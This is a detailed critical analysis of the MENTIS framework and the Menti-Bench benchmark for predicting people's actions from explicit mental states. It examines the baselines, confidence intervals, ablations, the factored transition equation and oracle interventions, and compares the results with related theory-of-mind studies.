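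Tests on real choices also need a different kind of score, because people in the same situation do different things. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, and tested it on participants whose data they had kept out of the training. The score is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, and lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the same language model without this training and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the person's actual choice, so even a model trained specifically to predict people left considerable uncertainty about what they would do.

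Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, went a step further and scored models on how well they predict the whole distribution of answers in a group. They combined 20 datasets of answers from people in more than 130 countries. In simplified form, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − distance from the model's prediction to people's answers / distance from an even split to people's answers)

so that a perfect prediction gets 100 and an even split gets 0. Suppose 70% of people choose one option and 30% choose the other. The even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% and 40% is off by 10, so it scores 50. A model that is certain everyone will choose the more popular option is off by 30, so it scores −50. On Menti-Bench, the same certainty would earn full marks.

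The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, though newer models may well do better. The paper also found that training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree and made them worse where people are divided. If 98.5 is a typical individual's score, Menti-Bench consists almost entirely of questions where people agree, so its scores are weak evidence of how MENTIS would handle situations in which people would respond differently from one another.

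Neither of these tests could replace Menti-Bench, since neither dataset includes annotated beliefs or successor states. Centaur's data also come mostly from experiments on learning and decision-making, such as choosing between slot machines, and Binz and colleagues list social psychology among the areas they still want to add. *SimBench* includes many survey answers and hypothetical choices, such as whether to divert a runaway train, and people don't always do what they say they would. A stronger test of MWM would combine Menti-Bench's everyday scenes with a record of what people in such scenes actually did, and would have systems assign a probability to each option.

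### How precise the scores are

Some systems' scores differ only slightly, so the size of the test matters. A single record accounts for 0.22 points of the overall score, 1 point of the picture-story score and 3.6 points of the video score. Treating F1 as accuracy gives MENTIS's best score of 90.7 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88 to 93. For a system that gets 25 of the 28 videos right (89%), the interval is about 73 to 96. Fei and Zhao give a formula for such intervals but don't report any with their results.

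These intervals account only for chance in which scenes were included in the test, and they assume that the 448 records resemble a random sample of similar scenes. They don't cover differences between repeated runs of the same language model or between cultures. The stories are in English, and Fei and Zhao acknowledge that the judgments about norms reflect what the authors and annotators considered defensible.

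The record counts are also inconsistent. Fei and Zhao say that every reported result excludes the 30 records they used to compare scoring methods, but the results tables cover all 448. Either the 30 came from outside the published set, which the paper doesn't mention, or the tables include them. The effect is probably small. Even if the best system answered all 30 correctly, removing them would lower its score only from 90.7 to about 90.0.

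Fei and Zhao warn against using Menti-Bench as a leaderboard for ranking models, and they treat the exact differences on pictures and videos as only a rough guide. They consider the benchmark large enough to compare two systems on the same records, which is more precise than comparing separate scores because both systems face equally hard scenes. For this comparison they propose McNemar's test, which uses only the records where one system is right and the other is wrong. If the systems are equally good, each should be right on about half of these records.

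Suppose one system wins 12 such records and the other wins eight, a difference of 0.9 points. Equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so this would be very weak evidence that one is better. Even if one system won every record on which they differed, it would need at least six wins for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A difference of less than about 1.3 points on the full set therefore cannot be significant on this test. A larger difference might not be either, depending on how many records each system wins, and Fei and Zhao don't publish those counts.

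## How much explicit mental states improve prediction

With all eight language models, MENTIS predicted the right action more often than five simpler ways of using the same model. Fei and Zhao take this as proof that explicit mental modeling is necessary for predicting human decisions. The scores show that MENTIS helps on Menti-Bench, but it is harder to tell how much of the help comes from writing mental states down, because the simpler systems could reason about minds too.

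### From a direct answer to MENTIS

The table gives the average final-action F1 of the eight models under each system.

| System | What the language model does | Average F1 | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Reads the story and names an option | 63.3 | |
| Chain-of-thought | Reasons in writing, then answers | 74.6 | 11.3 |
| Majority vote | Reasons six separate times, and the most common answer wins | 77.9 | 3.3 |
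| Free-text state | Writes notes on the state of the scene, then answers | 80.3 | 2.4 |
| Structured state | Fills in the fields of the joint state, then answers | 82.6 | 2.3 |
| MENTIS | Also writes the target's observation, simulates all six options and scores them | 87.9 | 5.3 |

Chain-of-thought prompting tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. In the scene with Amy's painting, the model might write that Lisa has told Amy to ask before moving her gear, that Amy remembers this, and so she will ask. This instruction produces almost half of the total improvement between answering directly and using MENTIS.

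The majority vote, also called self-consistency, corrects some random mistakes. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its chains and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other five options. A vote among six chains will then pick the right answer about 89% of the time, with ties broken at random. But voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. If the model overlooks Lisa's rule in 60% of its chains and chooses the same wrong option each time, the vote will pick that option just as often. Voting adds only 3.3 points on average, which suggests that most of the mistakes left after chain-of-thought are consistent ones.

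The next two systems have the model describe the scene before it answers. In the first, the model writes notes in any form. In the second, it fills in the physical and mental fields of the joint state. Neither system simulates what would happen next.

Fei and Zhao present the systems as a ladder on which each rung adds one commitment, but some rungs don't fit that description. The free-text system replaces the six votes instead of building on them. The last rung adds the observation, the simulation and the evaluator together, so we can't tell which of them produces the 5.3-point gain. The evaluator might produce much of this gain without any simulation, because it grades every option for social appropriateness and the answer key favors the most defensible action. Testing a system that filled in the joint state and then graded the six options without simulating futures would have shown how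 much the simulation adds.

### What the comparison says about "necessary"

Every system in the table reads the whole story, so even a model that answers directly can work out, without writing it down, that Lisa thinks Amy has finished painting. A model that reasons step by step may well write that belief down. The average lead of 24.6 points over direct answering therefore doesn't measure the value of explicit mental states. Voting alone recovers 14.6 of those points without any instruction to list beliefs.

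MENTIS's 10.0-point lead over voting is a fairer measure of what the whole procedure adds to unguided reasoning. Its lead over free-text notes is 7.6 points. Those notes already make the state explicit, so this smaller lead reflects the fixed format, the target's point of view and the simulation of each option.

The best evidence for writing the state down is that free-text notes beat a single chain of thought by 5.7 points, and the structured state beats it by 8.0. But the notes describe the physical scene as well as people's minds, so some of the gain could come from keeping track of who is standing where. Fei and Zhao did not test the two effects separately by having a model write only physical notes in one condition and only mental notes in another.

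The results support the claim that a procedure with explicit mental states makes current language models considerably more accurate on this test. They don't support calling those states literally "necessary", because a system that only votes among ordinary chains of thought gets nearly 78% of the scenes right, compared with about 31% when models see the options without the story. Property 3.1 doesn't establish necessity either, because it concerns predictors that see only the present physical scene.

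### Extra computation

A system may score higher simply because it uses more computation. Fei and Zhao argue that MENTIS's lead over six chains of thought rules this out, but MENTIS appears to call the language model more than six times. It needs one call to parse the scene, one to write the observation, at least one to split the options into actions and one to evaluate the branches. It also makes a physical and a mental prediction for each of the six options, which adds 12 calls if each prediction is separate. The total is then at least 16 calls, or 21 if the model also splits the options one at a time.

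Fei and Zhao say they logged the tokens used by each stage so that nobody would confuse extra calls with better modeling, but they don't include token counts in their results. In their discussion of future work, they also claim that no amount of sampling closes the gap, but they report results for only one number of votes, six.

More votes probably wouldn't close the gap, since the first six add so little. But a model could use 16 calls in other ways, such as considering each option separately or criticizing its first answer and trying again, without filling in any mental fields. MENTIS has to beat a system like that before we can rule out computation as a cause of the last 5.3 points. Computation is less likely to explain the structured state's gain, since the structured state seems to need only one or two calls and still beats six votes by 4.7 points.

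The direct-answer baseline may also be weaker than these models are in ordinary use, which is another reason to put little weight on the 24.6 points. All the main runs used medium reasoning effort, a setting that lets most of these models reason privately before they reply. If they did so when answering directly, asking them to reason step by step should add little. But it adds 9.6 points for gpt-5.6-sol, nearly as much as the 11.1 points it adds for gpt-4.1, an older model with no private reasoning. Perhaps the direct prompt suppressed the private reasoning.

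The scores also come without significance tests, but the lead over voting is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. With gpt-5.6-sol, MENTIS gets about 42 scenes wrong and voting about 73. The least favorable case for MENTIS is that the two systems never fail on the same scene. MENTIS would then be right in 73 of their disagreements and wrong in 42, and equally good systems would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the other seven models.

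The smaller gains are less certain. With gpt-5.6-sol, MENTIS scores 3.2 points higher than the structured state, a difference of about 14 scenes that may not be statistically significant. Free-text notes beat voting by only 0.4 points with the same model, or about two scenes. Every step raises the score for every model, which is somewhat reassuring, but all eight models were tested on the same 448 stories, so their results aren't independent.

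### Weaker models and stronger ones

gen-ai.news reported that relatively weak models equipped with the framework can outperform stronger ones. This is true of a particular comparison. With MENTIS, gpt-4.1 scores 84.9, while gpt-5.6-sol with a majority vote scores 83.6. The difference is about six scenes, so the two are practically tied. Claude-haiku-4-5 is a better example, since MENTIS takes it to 86.1.

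In both cases, only the weaker model uses MENTIS. With MENTIS, gpt-5.6-sol scores 90.7. With the structured state alone it scores 87.5, which is higher than four of the other models score with the full MENTIS pipeline. The results therefore don't support gen-ai.news's further suggestion that the architecture and the information it models matter more than model size. A method that doesn't model mental states can also put a weaker model ahead. With a plain majority vote, gpt-4.1 scores 73.2, compared with 69.6 for gpt-5.6-sol answering directly.

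The language model that served as pseudo-agent and judge may also have helped the weaker models. Fei and Zhao used the same one throughout so that only the world model would vary, but they don't name it. If it only split options into actions, it probably helped little, because that stage causes few errors. Fei and Zhao don't make clear whether the judge role includes the evaluator. If it does, a possibly stronger model scored the options for gpt-4.1.

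In points, MENTIS helps weaker models more. Its lead over voting is 11.7 points for gpt-4.1 and 7.1 for gpt-5.6-sol. A weaker model also makes more mistakes that a better procedure could correct, so it makes sense to compare the share of mistakes that disappear:

share removed = (MENTIS score − voting score) / (100 − voting score)

The procedure closes 44% of the gap to the human score for gpt-4.1 (11.7 of 26.8 points) and 43% for gpt-5.6-sol (7.1 of 16.4). The other six models fall between 43% and 52%, with no clear trend from weak to strong. The shrinking lead therefore reflects how few points stronger models have left to gain, and isn't evidence that they have less use for the procedure. A model that scored 95 on its own could gain only 3.5 points before it matched the human score.

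Nobody appears to have published MENTIS results for models released since the study, so it isn't known whether the procedure removes a similar share of their mistakes.

### What the ablations removed

Fei and Zhao also tested MENTIS with parts removed. Without the mental state and mental observation, the average falls from 87.9 to 75.8. Without the physical state and physical observation, it falls to 71.4. When the system keeps both halves but predicts their next states independently, the average is 81.5. These versions rank in the same order for all eight models.

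The paper concludes that MENTIS needs its mental half, its physical half, and the connection between them. But with either half removed, MENTIS scores below the majority vote for every model, even though the voting system keeps no separate record of either half. If removing the mental half took away only mental information, the remaining pipeline should do at least as well as the majority vote, unless unguided reasoning from the story supplies more of that information.

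It probably does, because the voting system can reread the story and the evaluator in MENTIS cannot. In Amy's scene, the evaluator would still have to grade whether asking Lisa to move the bag fits Amy's beliefs and goals, but without a record of them it could only guess from the wording of the options and the physical record. Part of the 12.1-point loss therefore comes from disrupting a pipeline that depends on the missing fields.

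The ablation could also understate the value of mental information. According to an appendix, it hides the mental half from the evaluation, which suggests that earlier stages could still use that half. The simulator might then use Lisa's intentions to predict whether she will clear the chair, and that prediction would reach the evaluator through the physical record.

Removing the physical half causes a larger loss than removing the mental half, which is awkward for a study about mental states if the size of a loss measures importance. A likely explanation is that the physical half includes what people say, where they look and how they hold themselves, from which an evaluator can infer some of their thoughts. But an evaluator that knows only that Lisa thinks Amy has finished painting cannot work out that a sports bag is blocking the desk.

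The version with separate transitions is the most informative of the three because the evaluator still receives both halves, and only the quality of the predicted futures changes. A physical simulator that ignores minds might leave the bag on the chair after Amy asks Lisa to move it, because the arrangement of the room doesn't imply that Lisa will agree. This version scores 81.5, slightly below the 82.6 of the structured state, which simulates nothing. Simulating the future seems to help only when it combines what is happening in the room with what people think about it.

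Changing a mental state would be a better test than deleting it. *MindWorldBench* (2026) uses this design to evaluate systems that turn a picture into a video. Its 744 cases share 372 images, and paired cases use the same image but change what the person in it believes, wants or perceives. The prompt leaves out what the person intends to do, so a system has to infer the behavior from the mental state. Menti-Bench could use a similar design. For example, if Lisa had told Amy to move her gear whenever she likes, a good system would change its answer. Fei and Zhao recommend pairs like this for future benchmarks.

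### Results by scene and medium

If explicit mental states cause the improvement, it should be largest in scenes where the decision depends on other people's minds. Fei and Zhao report scores by scene type only for gpt-5.6-sol.

| Scene category | Direct answer | Majority vote | MENTIS | Gain over direct answer | Gain over vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 66.5 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 26.4 | 7.7 |
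| Object or resource | 74.0 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| Spatial or perceptual | 71.0 | 82.0 | 89.5 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| Risk or norm | 70.0 | 82.3 | 89.7 | 19.7 | 7.4 |

MENTIS improves on direct answering by 12.4 points more in interpersonal scenes than in scenes about objects, which Fei and Zhao regard as confirmation of their central claim. When MENTIS is compared with the majority vote instead, this difference shrinks to 1.9 points, so ordinary reasoning accounts for about 85% of the interpersonal advantage. The gains over voting in the other two categories are almost the same as the interpersonal gain, and they amount to only about four scenes each.

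Step-by-step reasoning about an interpersonal scene presumably includes reasoning about what people think and want, and the large improvement suggests that this matters a great deal. The table gives much less reason to think that the explicit format of MENTIS matters more in interpersonal scenes than elsewhere. Fei and Zhao also write that the machinery helps three times as much on interpersonal scenes as on object scenes, but the ratio in their figures is 1.9 when the baseline is direct answering and 1.3 when it is voting.

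The gain over direct answering varies little by setting, from 19.1 points in institutions to 22.8 in businesses, as one would expect if different settings call for much the same reasoning.

When gpt-5.6-sol answers directly, it scores 70.8 on text, 67.0 on pictures and 64.8 on video. With MENTIS, it scores 90.5, 91.2 and 90.9. Fei and Zhao credit the structured state with closing the gap, since it puts all three kinds of story into the same format. But voting had already reduced the gap between text and video from 6.0 points to 1.8, and 1.8 points is about half of one video in a set of 28.

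They also tested whether the systems use the pictures and sound. Replacing pictures with neutral captions lowered MENTIS's score by 6.4 points and direct answering's by 2.8. Removing the sound from videos lowered the scores by 6.1 and 2.7 points. When the frames were also out of order, MENTIS lost another 4.1 points, and with the soundtrack alone it scored 72.1. These results suggest that MENTIS uses more of the evidence than direct answering does, although the 6.1-point drop corresponds to fewer than two videos.

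### Stating a belief and predicting an action

MENTIS assumes that a language model predicts actions better when given the relevant beliefs. Other researchers have examined this more directly by asking models separate questions about a person's belief and her behavior.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of chips in a supermarket has gone moldy inside, and Mary picks it up and walks to the cashier. One question asks whether Mary knows about the mold, and another asks whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold. Most of the larger models answered the first type of question correctly more than 95% of the time, but many did at least 30 points worse on the second. GPT-4o-mini fell from 93.0% to 40.6%, worse than guessing between two options. It often predicted what a character would do if she knew what the reader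 knows. In a later version of the paper, GPT-5 still showed a large drop. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, was the only model to get more than 80% of the behavior questions right, at 84.1%.

Reminding a model of a character's mental state can recover part of the loss. On the same stories, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly recognized mental states 99.4% of the time and correctly predicted behavior 28.9% of the time. With the reminder in the prompt, its accuracy at predicting behavior rose to 63.2%. This is good evidence for the basic idea behind MENTIS, since the model could already identify the mental state and mostly needed a prompt to use it. However, Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and 63.2% is not far above guessing.

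In the same paper, the best prompt without examples raised Llama's score on a test of nested beliefs from 41.4% to 47.5%. Showing it several answered questions from the same group of stories raised the score to 60.3%. Qwen-2.5-7B improved similarly. This suggests that worked examples can help more than explicit notes about beliefs, at least for these small models, but Fei and Zhao's ladder doesn't include a system that receives worked examples.

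More recent models still sometimes state a person's beliefs correctly but fail to use them when predicting what that person will do. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on household tasks in which people move objects out of one another's sight. The models listed what each person believed and, in a separate request, said where a particular person would go to fetch an object. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed everyone's beliefs correctly in 203 of 218 cases, but in 26 of those it still named the wrong place. Without the correct beliefs in the prompt, it named the right place in 188 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 191 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 183. Adding those beliefs to the prompt raised all three scores to 218.

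That result favors writing beliefs down, but the models were given correct beliefs, whereas MENTIS has to infer them. The question was also about where the person thinks the object is, so a model with the list of beliefs only had to look up the answer.

Written beliefs helped less when the decision was hard. In a scheduling task, Yin and colleagues asked models to plan five meetings from the point of view of people with incomplete information about one another's calendars. Claude identified the beliefs correctly in all 455 cases but produced the best plan in only 309 (67.9%). On a subset of these stories, Claude's rate of producing the best plan rose from 69% to 77% when the prompt stated the beliefs in words and to 84% when the prompt stated them in symbols. GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at about 80% in all three conditions.

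Most of the scheduling errors were probably errors of planning rather than failures to use beliefs, because in 96% of the cases the best plan for the real calendars was also the best plan for the person's mistaken picture of them. The 19 cases in which the two plans differ are a better test of whether a model uses beliefs. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved 10 of them, and Gemini solved all 19. Explicit beliefs have the best chance of helping on tasks like Menti-Bench, which offers six ready-made actions and needs no such planning.

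Some attempts to turn beliefs into behavior have failed. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) tested whether explicit representations of beliefs helped GPT-4o-mini choose actions in a simulated scenario, and found no clear pattern across tasks. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) had 16 models that handle both images and text coordinate through nonverbal signals. Telling them to reason at a particular depth about each other's minds did not reliably change their behavior. Most could not produce coherent signals, and their partners often failed to act on the signals they received. In that experiment the models had to act themselves, which is harder than picking a character's next action from a list.

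None of these studies compares two systems that differ only in whether they must base predictions on explicit beliefs. Doering and colleagues come closest with two networks for simulated pedestrians, only one of which had to base its predictions on its estimates of beliefs and desires. The networks' accuracy clearly differed when the pedestrians held combinations of beliefs that were absent from training. With the most evidence revealed, the network that had to use its estimates predicted the right destination 51.9% of the time for familiar pedestrians, compared with 43.6% for the other network. For new pedestrians, it was right 55.9% of the time, compared with 44.9%. Training on beliefs also improved the network that could bypass them, so requiring predictions to use beliefs explains only part of the benefit.

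This is better evidence for explicit beliefs than the Menti-Bench ladder provides, but it comes from a small artificial world in which the researchers knew every belief. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that learned beliefs as hidden variables, without labels, and often matched or beat other methods at predicting actions in text stories. MENTIS states beliefs in words, but these results suggest that a system can also benefit from tracking beliefs that are neither put into words nor learned from labeled examples.

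## Simulating transitions, the main limitation

Even with its best language model, MENTIS picks the wrong action in about 42 of the 448 scenes, compared with about seven for people. Fei and Zhao attribute most of this gap to the transition, the stage that predicts what would follow from each option. Their evidence comes from oracle interventions, in which they replace one predicted intermediate result with its gold annotation and measure how much the score rises. The results show that simulation goes wrong, but they give much weaker support to the claim that it is the main limitation. Some of the errors may also come from the equation that defines a transition.

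### The transition equation

A transition starts from the present joint state, with its physical half p and mental half m, and from the target's action, which has a physical carrier and a mental content. The probability of the next state, (p′, m′), is the product of two factors:

P(p′, m′ | p, m, action) = P(p′ | p, m, carrier) × P(m′ | p, m, carrier, content)

The first factor predicts the next physical state. It depends on p because distances, obstacles and locked doors limit what can happen, and on m because other people react according to what they believe and want. For example, if Amy asks Lisa to move her sports bag, the bag's next position depends on whether Lisa is willing.

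The content of the action is missing from this factor because an intention has no physical effect without a carrier.

The second factor predicts the next mental state from all four inputs. In one of Fei and Zhao's examples, Bob is afraid in a dark room, and Alice walks toward him and tells him not to worry because she is there. The darkness is part of p, and Bob's fear is part of m. Alice's voice and approach are the carrier, and reassurance is the content. Given these inputs, Bob will likely feel somewhat relieved.

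Including the content here creates a risk, because Bob can hear Alice's words but has no direct access to what she means by them. Suppose she would say "leave now" in exactly the same way whether she meant it as an order or a joke. Her intended meaning can then affect her own next mental state but not Bob's. The equation allows it to affect both, so an implementation has to prevent Alice's private meaning from affecting Bob's next mental state.

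### Other people's reactions

The equation treats only the target's action as given. To account for what everyone else might do, Fei and Zhao average over the possibilities. If b stands for the other people's actions, then

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × P(b | s)

where the sum covers every possible b. To get P(b | s), the simulator works out what each person can observe and predicts an action from that, so nobody acts on facts they don't know.

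Suppose Bob is searching the living room for a gift and has a 10% chance of trying the kitchen next. The simulator predicts one future in which he goes to the kitchen and one in which he stays, and gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

P(b | s) depends on the state before Alice acts, not on her action. That works when everyone moves at the same moment, but people often act to get a response. If Alice points to the kitchen, the chance that Bob goes there may rise to 80%, but the formula, read literally, would still use 10%. Making Bob's probabilities depend on the carrier of Alice's action would fix this. The two-factor equation doesn't have this problem because its physical factor already includes the carrier.

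### How a gesture changes two minds

In Fei and Zhao's gift example, Alice points Bob toward the kitchen to keep him away from the closet. Her words and gesture are the carrier, and her decision to redirect his search is the content.

The physical factor has to use Bob's mental state. He wants the gift and doesn't know where it is, so he is likely to follow the hint. The mental factor has to update both people's mental states, since Bob now suspects the gift is in the kitchen and Alice thinks her surprise is safe. Her plan to mislead him explains her next mental state but must not be included in his, since he would stop searching the kitchen if he knew about it.

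In this single step, Alice points, Bob believes her, he walks to the kitchen, and she sees him go, with each event depending on the one before. The equation can't represent that chain. It uses the same starting information to predict p′ and m′ separately, so Bob's walk can't depend on whether he believed the hint, and Alice's relief can't depend on whether he went.

### When the two halves disagree

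The effect is easiest to see with a chance event. Suppose a woman is watching a glass at the edge of a table, and the glass falls with probability 0.5. She will see whether it falls, so her belief should match the outcome.

The factored equation gives the right probability for each half on its own. The glass falls with probability 0.5, and the probability that she believes it fell is also 0.5. But because m′ doesn't depend on p′, the equation multiplies these numbers and gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. In two of them, she thinks the glass is standing when it is on the floor, or thinks it fell when it is standing. These mismatches should never happen, but the model gives them a total probability of 0.5.

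If the glass falls with probability q, the chance of a mismatch is 2q(1 − q), which is about 10% when q is 0.95 and zero when the outcome is certain. The assumption is therefore harmless when the present state and the action determine what happens next.

We can rarely be that certain how another person will respond. Suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob believes Alice's hint, and he goes to the kitchen if he believes it and stays where he is if he doesn't. The equation gives a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) that he goes without believing the hint and a 16% chance that he believes it but stays. Bob's action therefore contradicts his belief in 32% of the simulated futures.

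The chain rule of probability provides an exact alternative:

P(p′, m′ | p, m, action) = P(p′ | p, m, action) × P(m′ | p′, p, m, action)

The only important difference is that the mental factor now takes the next physical state as an input. In MENTIS, neither the physical nor the mental module takes the other's prediction as an input, and Fei and Zhao say the modules are coupled only through their shared inputs. Their ablation with separate transitions removed that coupling, but they didn't test a stronger coupling in which one module takes the other's output as an input.

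It is hard to know how often disagreement between the modules hurts MENTIS. Each module outputs one outcome instead of drawing one at random, and if both choose the most likely outcome, they will usually agree. They are more likely to disagree when the outcome is uncertain, for example when Lisa might or might not agree to move her bag. Fei and Zhao define a score for how well the physical and mental halves of a predicted state fit together, but report no results for it.

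### Whether beliefs update one step later

A defender of the equation could say that m′ describes people's minds before they have taken in the new scene. Likewise, in the standard POMDP loop, as Zhu sets it out, the agent observes the world only after it has changed. On this reading, the glass may be on the floor while the woman still thinks it is standing, until her next observation corrects her. The chance of a mismatch would still be 50%, but the mismatch would be brief and realistic, and she would never believe in a fall that hadn't happened.

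Fei and Zhao's examples don't fit this reading, although the equation allows it. In the gift example, the same successor state includes Bob searching the kitchen and Alice thinking he is heading to the wrong place. In the scene with Amy's painting, the gold successor state for the correct option includes Lisa clearing the chair and Amy already feeling relieved.

A delay would also be a problem for MENTIS, which simulates one step and then scores it. If Amy's relief came a step later, the score would not account for it. And a delay can't explain the mismatch in Bob's case, because his belief is the reason he walks to the kitchen, so it has to come before the walk.

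The simplest fix is to predict the events in causal order. The simulator would first predict how Bob interprets the gesture, then what he does, and then what Alice thinks when she sees it. The physical and mental predictions could no longer run in parallel, but they would describe the same future.

### What the oracle interventions found

Fei and Zhao ran the oracle interventions only on gpt-5.6-sol, which scores 90.7 with the ordinary pipeline. They corrected each stage alone and then tried several combinations.

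| Stages corrected | Final-action F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | |
| Action | 91.4 | 0.7 |
| Observation | 92.4 | 1.7 |
| State | 93.5 | 2.8 |
| Transition | 94.2 | 3.5 |
| State and observation | 94.6 | 3.9 |
| Observation and transition | 95.3 | 4.6 |
| State and transition | 95.8 | 5.1 |
| State, observation and transition | 96.5 | 5.8 |
| All four | 97.0 | 6.3 |

People score 98.5, which leaves a gap of 7.8 points. Correcting the transition alone closes 3.5 points of the gap, or 45%, and correcting all four stages closes 6.3, or 81%. The remaining 1.5 points correspond to about seven scenes, where the errors could come from the evaluator, the decision rule or the difficulty of the scenes.

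The action result counts slightly against the framework. Fei and Zhao correct this stage by skipping it and using the text of each option as it stands. The pipeline then does a little better than when it splits each action into a carrier and a content, but only by about three scenes.

The four single gains add up to 8.7 points, well above the joint gain of 6.3, because one mistake can show up at two stages. For example, if the parser misses Lisa's rule about her gear, the mistake carries through to the simulation, and MENTIS may choose the option in which Amy moves the bag. Either the gold state or the gold successor states would prevent this, so the scene counts toward two of the single gains but only once toward the joint gain.

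Some of the transition's 3.5 points therefore come from correcting errors that began earlier. Averaging each stage's gain over every possible order of correction divides the credit more fairly. Fei and Zhao's figures include every combination needed to do this for the state, the observation and the transition. Correcting all three gains 5.8 points, of which about 2.7 come from the transition, 2.0 from the state and 1.2 from the observation. The transition still contributes the most, but its share of the gap to the human score falls from 45% to about 34%.

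### Testing the conclusion

Fei and Zhao conclude that most of the gap lies in transition simulation, but even the more generous figure is only 45%. They also write that the limit is in simulating how the world changes, "not representing what it currently is". But MENTIS represents the present in two stages, the parsed state and the target's observation, and correcting both gains 3.9 points, slightly more than correcting the transition. The difference is about two scenes, so the two gains are effectively tied.

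Correcting the transition beats correcting state parsing alone by 0.7 points, or about three scenes, which could be due to chance. Even if the two corrections gave different results on only three scenes, and the gold transition was right on all of them, two equally useful corrections would produce a three-to-nothing split a quarter of the time. The ranking also comes from only one language model. A weaker model might make more mistakes in reading a scene, which could make parsing the larger problem.

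Gold successor states may partly reveal the answer as well as correct the simulation. In Amy's scene, they record relief under the correct option and a damaged relationship under the closest wrong one. An evaluator that reads such annotations for all six options is nearly told whether each one is right. The gold state also contains hints, such as Lisa's rule, but it doesn't identify which option breaks that rule.

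Some of this help is legitimate, because the damage to the friendship is a real consequence of moving the bag and a perfect simulator would predict it. The system also still gets about 26 scenes wrong with the annotations, so they don't always reveal the answer. But people who know the correct answer may describe the other futures more harshly, and the paper doesn't report whether its annotators knew it. Fei and Zhao could ask new annotators to write the successor states without seeing the answer key. They could also give a model the options and their gold successor states without the story, and measure how often it finds the answer.

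Another reason to doubt that more accurate transitions will always help is that people act on the future they expect. An accurate simulation shows the woman whose mug someone has moved finding nothing if she walks to the table and getting her mug if she walks to the cabinet. An evaluator that compares these outcomes may rank the cabinet higher, but she will go to the table because she expects the mug to be there. A more accurate simulation makes this mistake more likely.

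MENTIS simulates every option from the true state and relies on the evaluator to allow for what the target doesn't know. Predicting her choice requires a simulation that starts from the world as she believes it is. A second simulation, from the true state, would then show what happens when she acts, and any difference between the two would predict her surprise. Few Menti-Bench scenes depend entirely on a false belief, so the oracle results provide little evidence about this problem.

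### Simulation errors elsewhere

Independent research gives good evidence that AI models are poor at simulating change. Much of it comes from text-based simulators, in which a language model reads a description of a situation and an action, then writes what happens next. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a benchmark built from text games and found it unreliable. According to *RLVR-World* (2025), GPT-4 was right 73.9% of the time when the action left the game's state unchanged and 51.6% of the time when it changed something.

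Models newer than GPT-4 also have trouble simulating transitions. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models by giving them the history of an agent's actions and asking them to predict how its environment would respond to the next action. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 49.57% of the 1,632 tasks, and all 20 models failed the same 631. Accuracy was lower for actions that affected more of the environment. When a change had to carry over to other objects that depended on it, as when deleting a folder breaks every link to the files inside, the average success rate was 5.1%.

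Alice's gesture has this structure, since it changes Bob's belief, then his location, and then Alice's belief about him. But the comparison with MENTIS is loose, because Saban and colleagues' tasks involve following an environment's rules, while language models were trained on a lot of text about how people react to each other. MENTIS's predictions also only need to be good enough to rank six options, so it can choose correctly even if some details of a simulated future are wrong.

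Models that predict video show a similar weakness with physical objects. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models against recordings of real robots and human hands. Each model received the first image and the exact sequence of movements, and had to generate a video of what followed. The robot or person failed at the task in about 40% of the attempts recorded under human control, for example by closing a gripper on empty air. A model that always predicts success would get these wrong, and in one case a model did show a robot picking up a piece of fruit that the real robot had missed.

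The models were much better at showing the robot's movement than its effect. Cosmos 3, for example, scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the robot's arm over the first 30 seconds, but 45.4 for the position of the object the arm was handling. Every model had such a gap. GE-Sim 2.0, the best overall model on the main robot, scored 73.5 for following the arm and objects over whole episodes of about two minutes, but 60.3 for getting the physical outcome right. In another example, the model predicted the arm's movement almost correctly but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

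The equivalent mistake in MENTIS would be to describe Amy's request accurately and then assume that Lisa agrees. Duan and colleagues did not show this mistake in predictions about people, and their models generate images rather than text. But their results, like the text-based ones, show that a model can represent an action well and still be wrong about its effects.

Together, these studies make Fei and Zhao's diagnosis more plausible than their own three-scene margin does. They show that simulating change is difficult, but they don't compare its difficulty with that of reading a social scene, so they can't show which limits MENTIS more.

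### Learning the transition from data

Fei and Zhao's main proposal is to train a model to predict transitions instead of prompting a general one. They would keep the physical and mental parts separate so that researchers can check each one. There is reason to expect some improvement. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, calls the large gap between prompted and fine-tuned models one of the field's most consistent findings. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which introduces models trained for this purpose, cites earlier work in which the benefit of fine-tuning depended on the environment's complexity and on how much of the relevant behavior the training data covered.

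Coverage is a serious obstacle. The text-game dataset contains 76,369 transitions from 31 games, while Menti-Bench has only 2,688 successor states to cover everyday life. Fei and Zhao's roadmap proposes learning from annotated successor states, but they ask everyone to keep Menti-Bench's gold annotations out of training data, so someone would have to write a new and much larger set.

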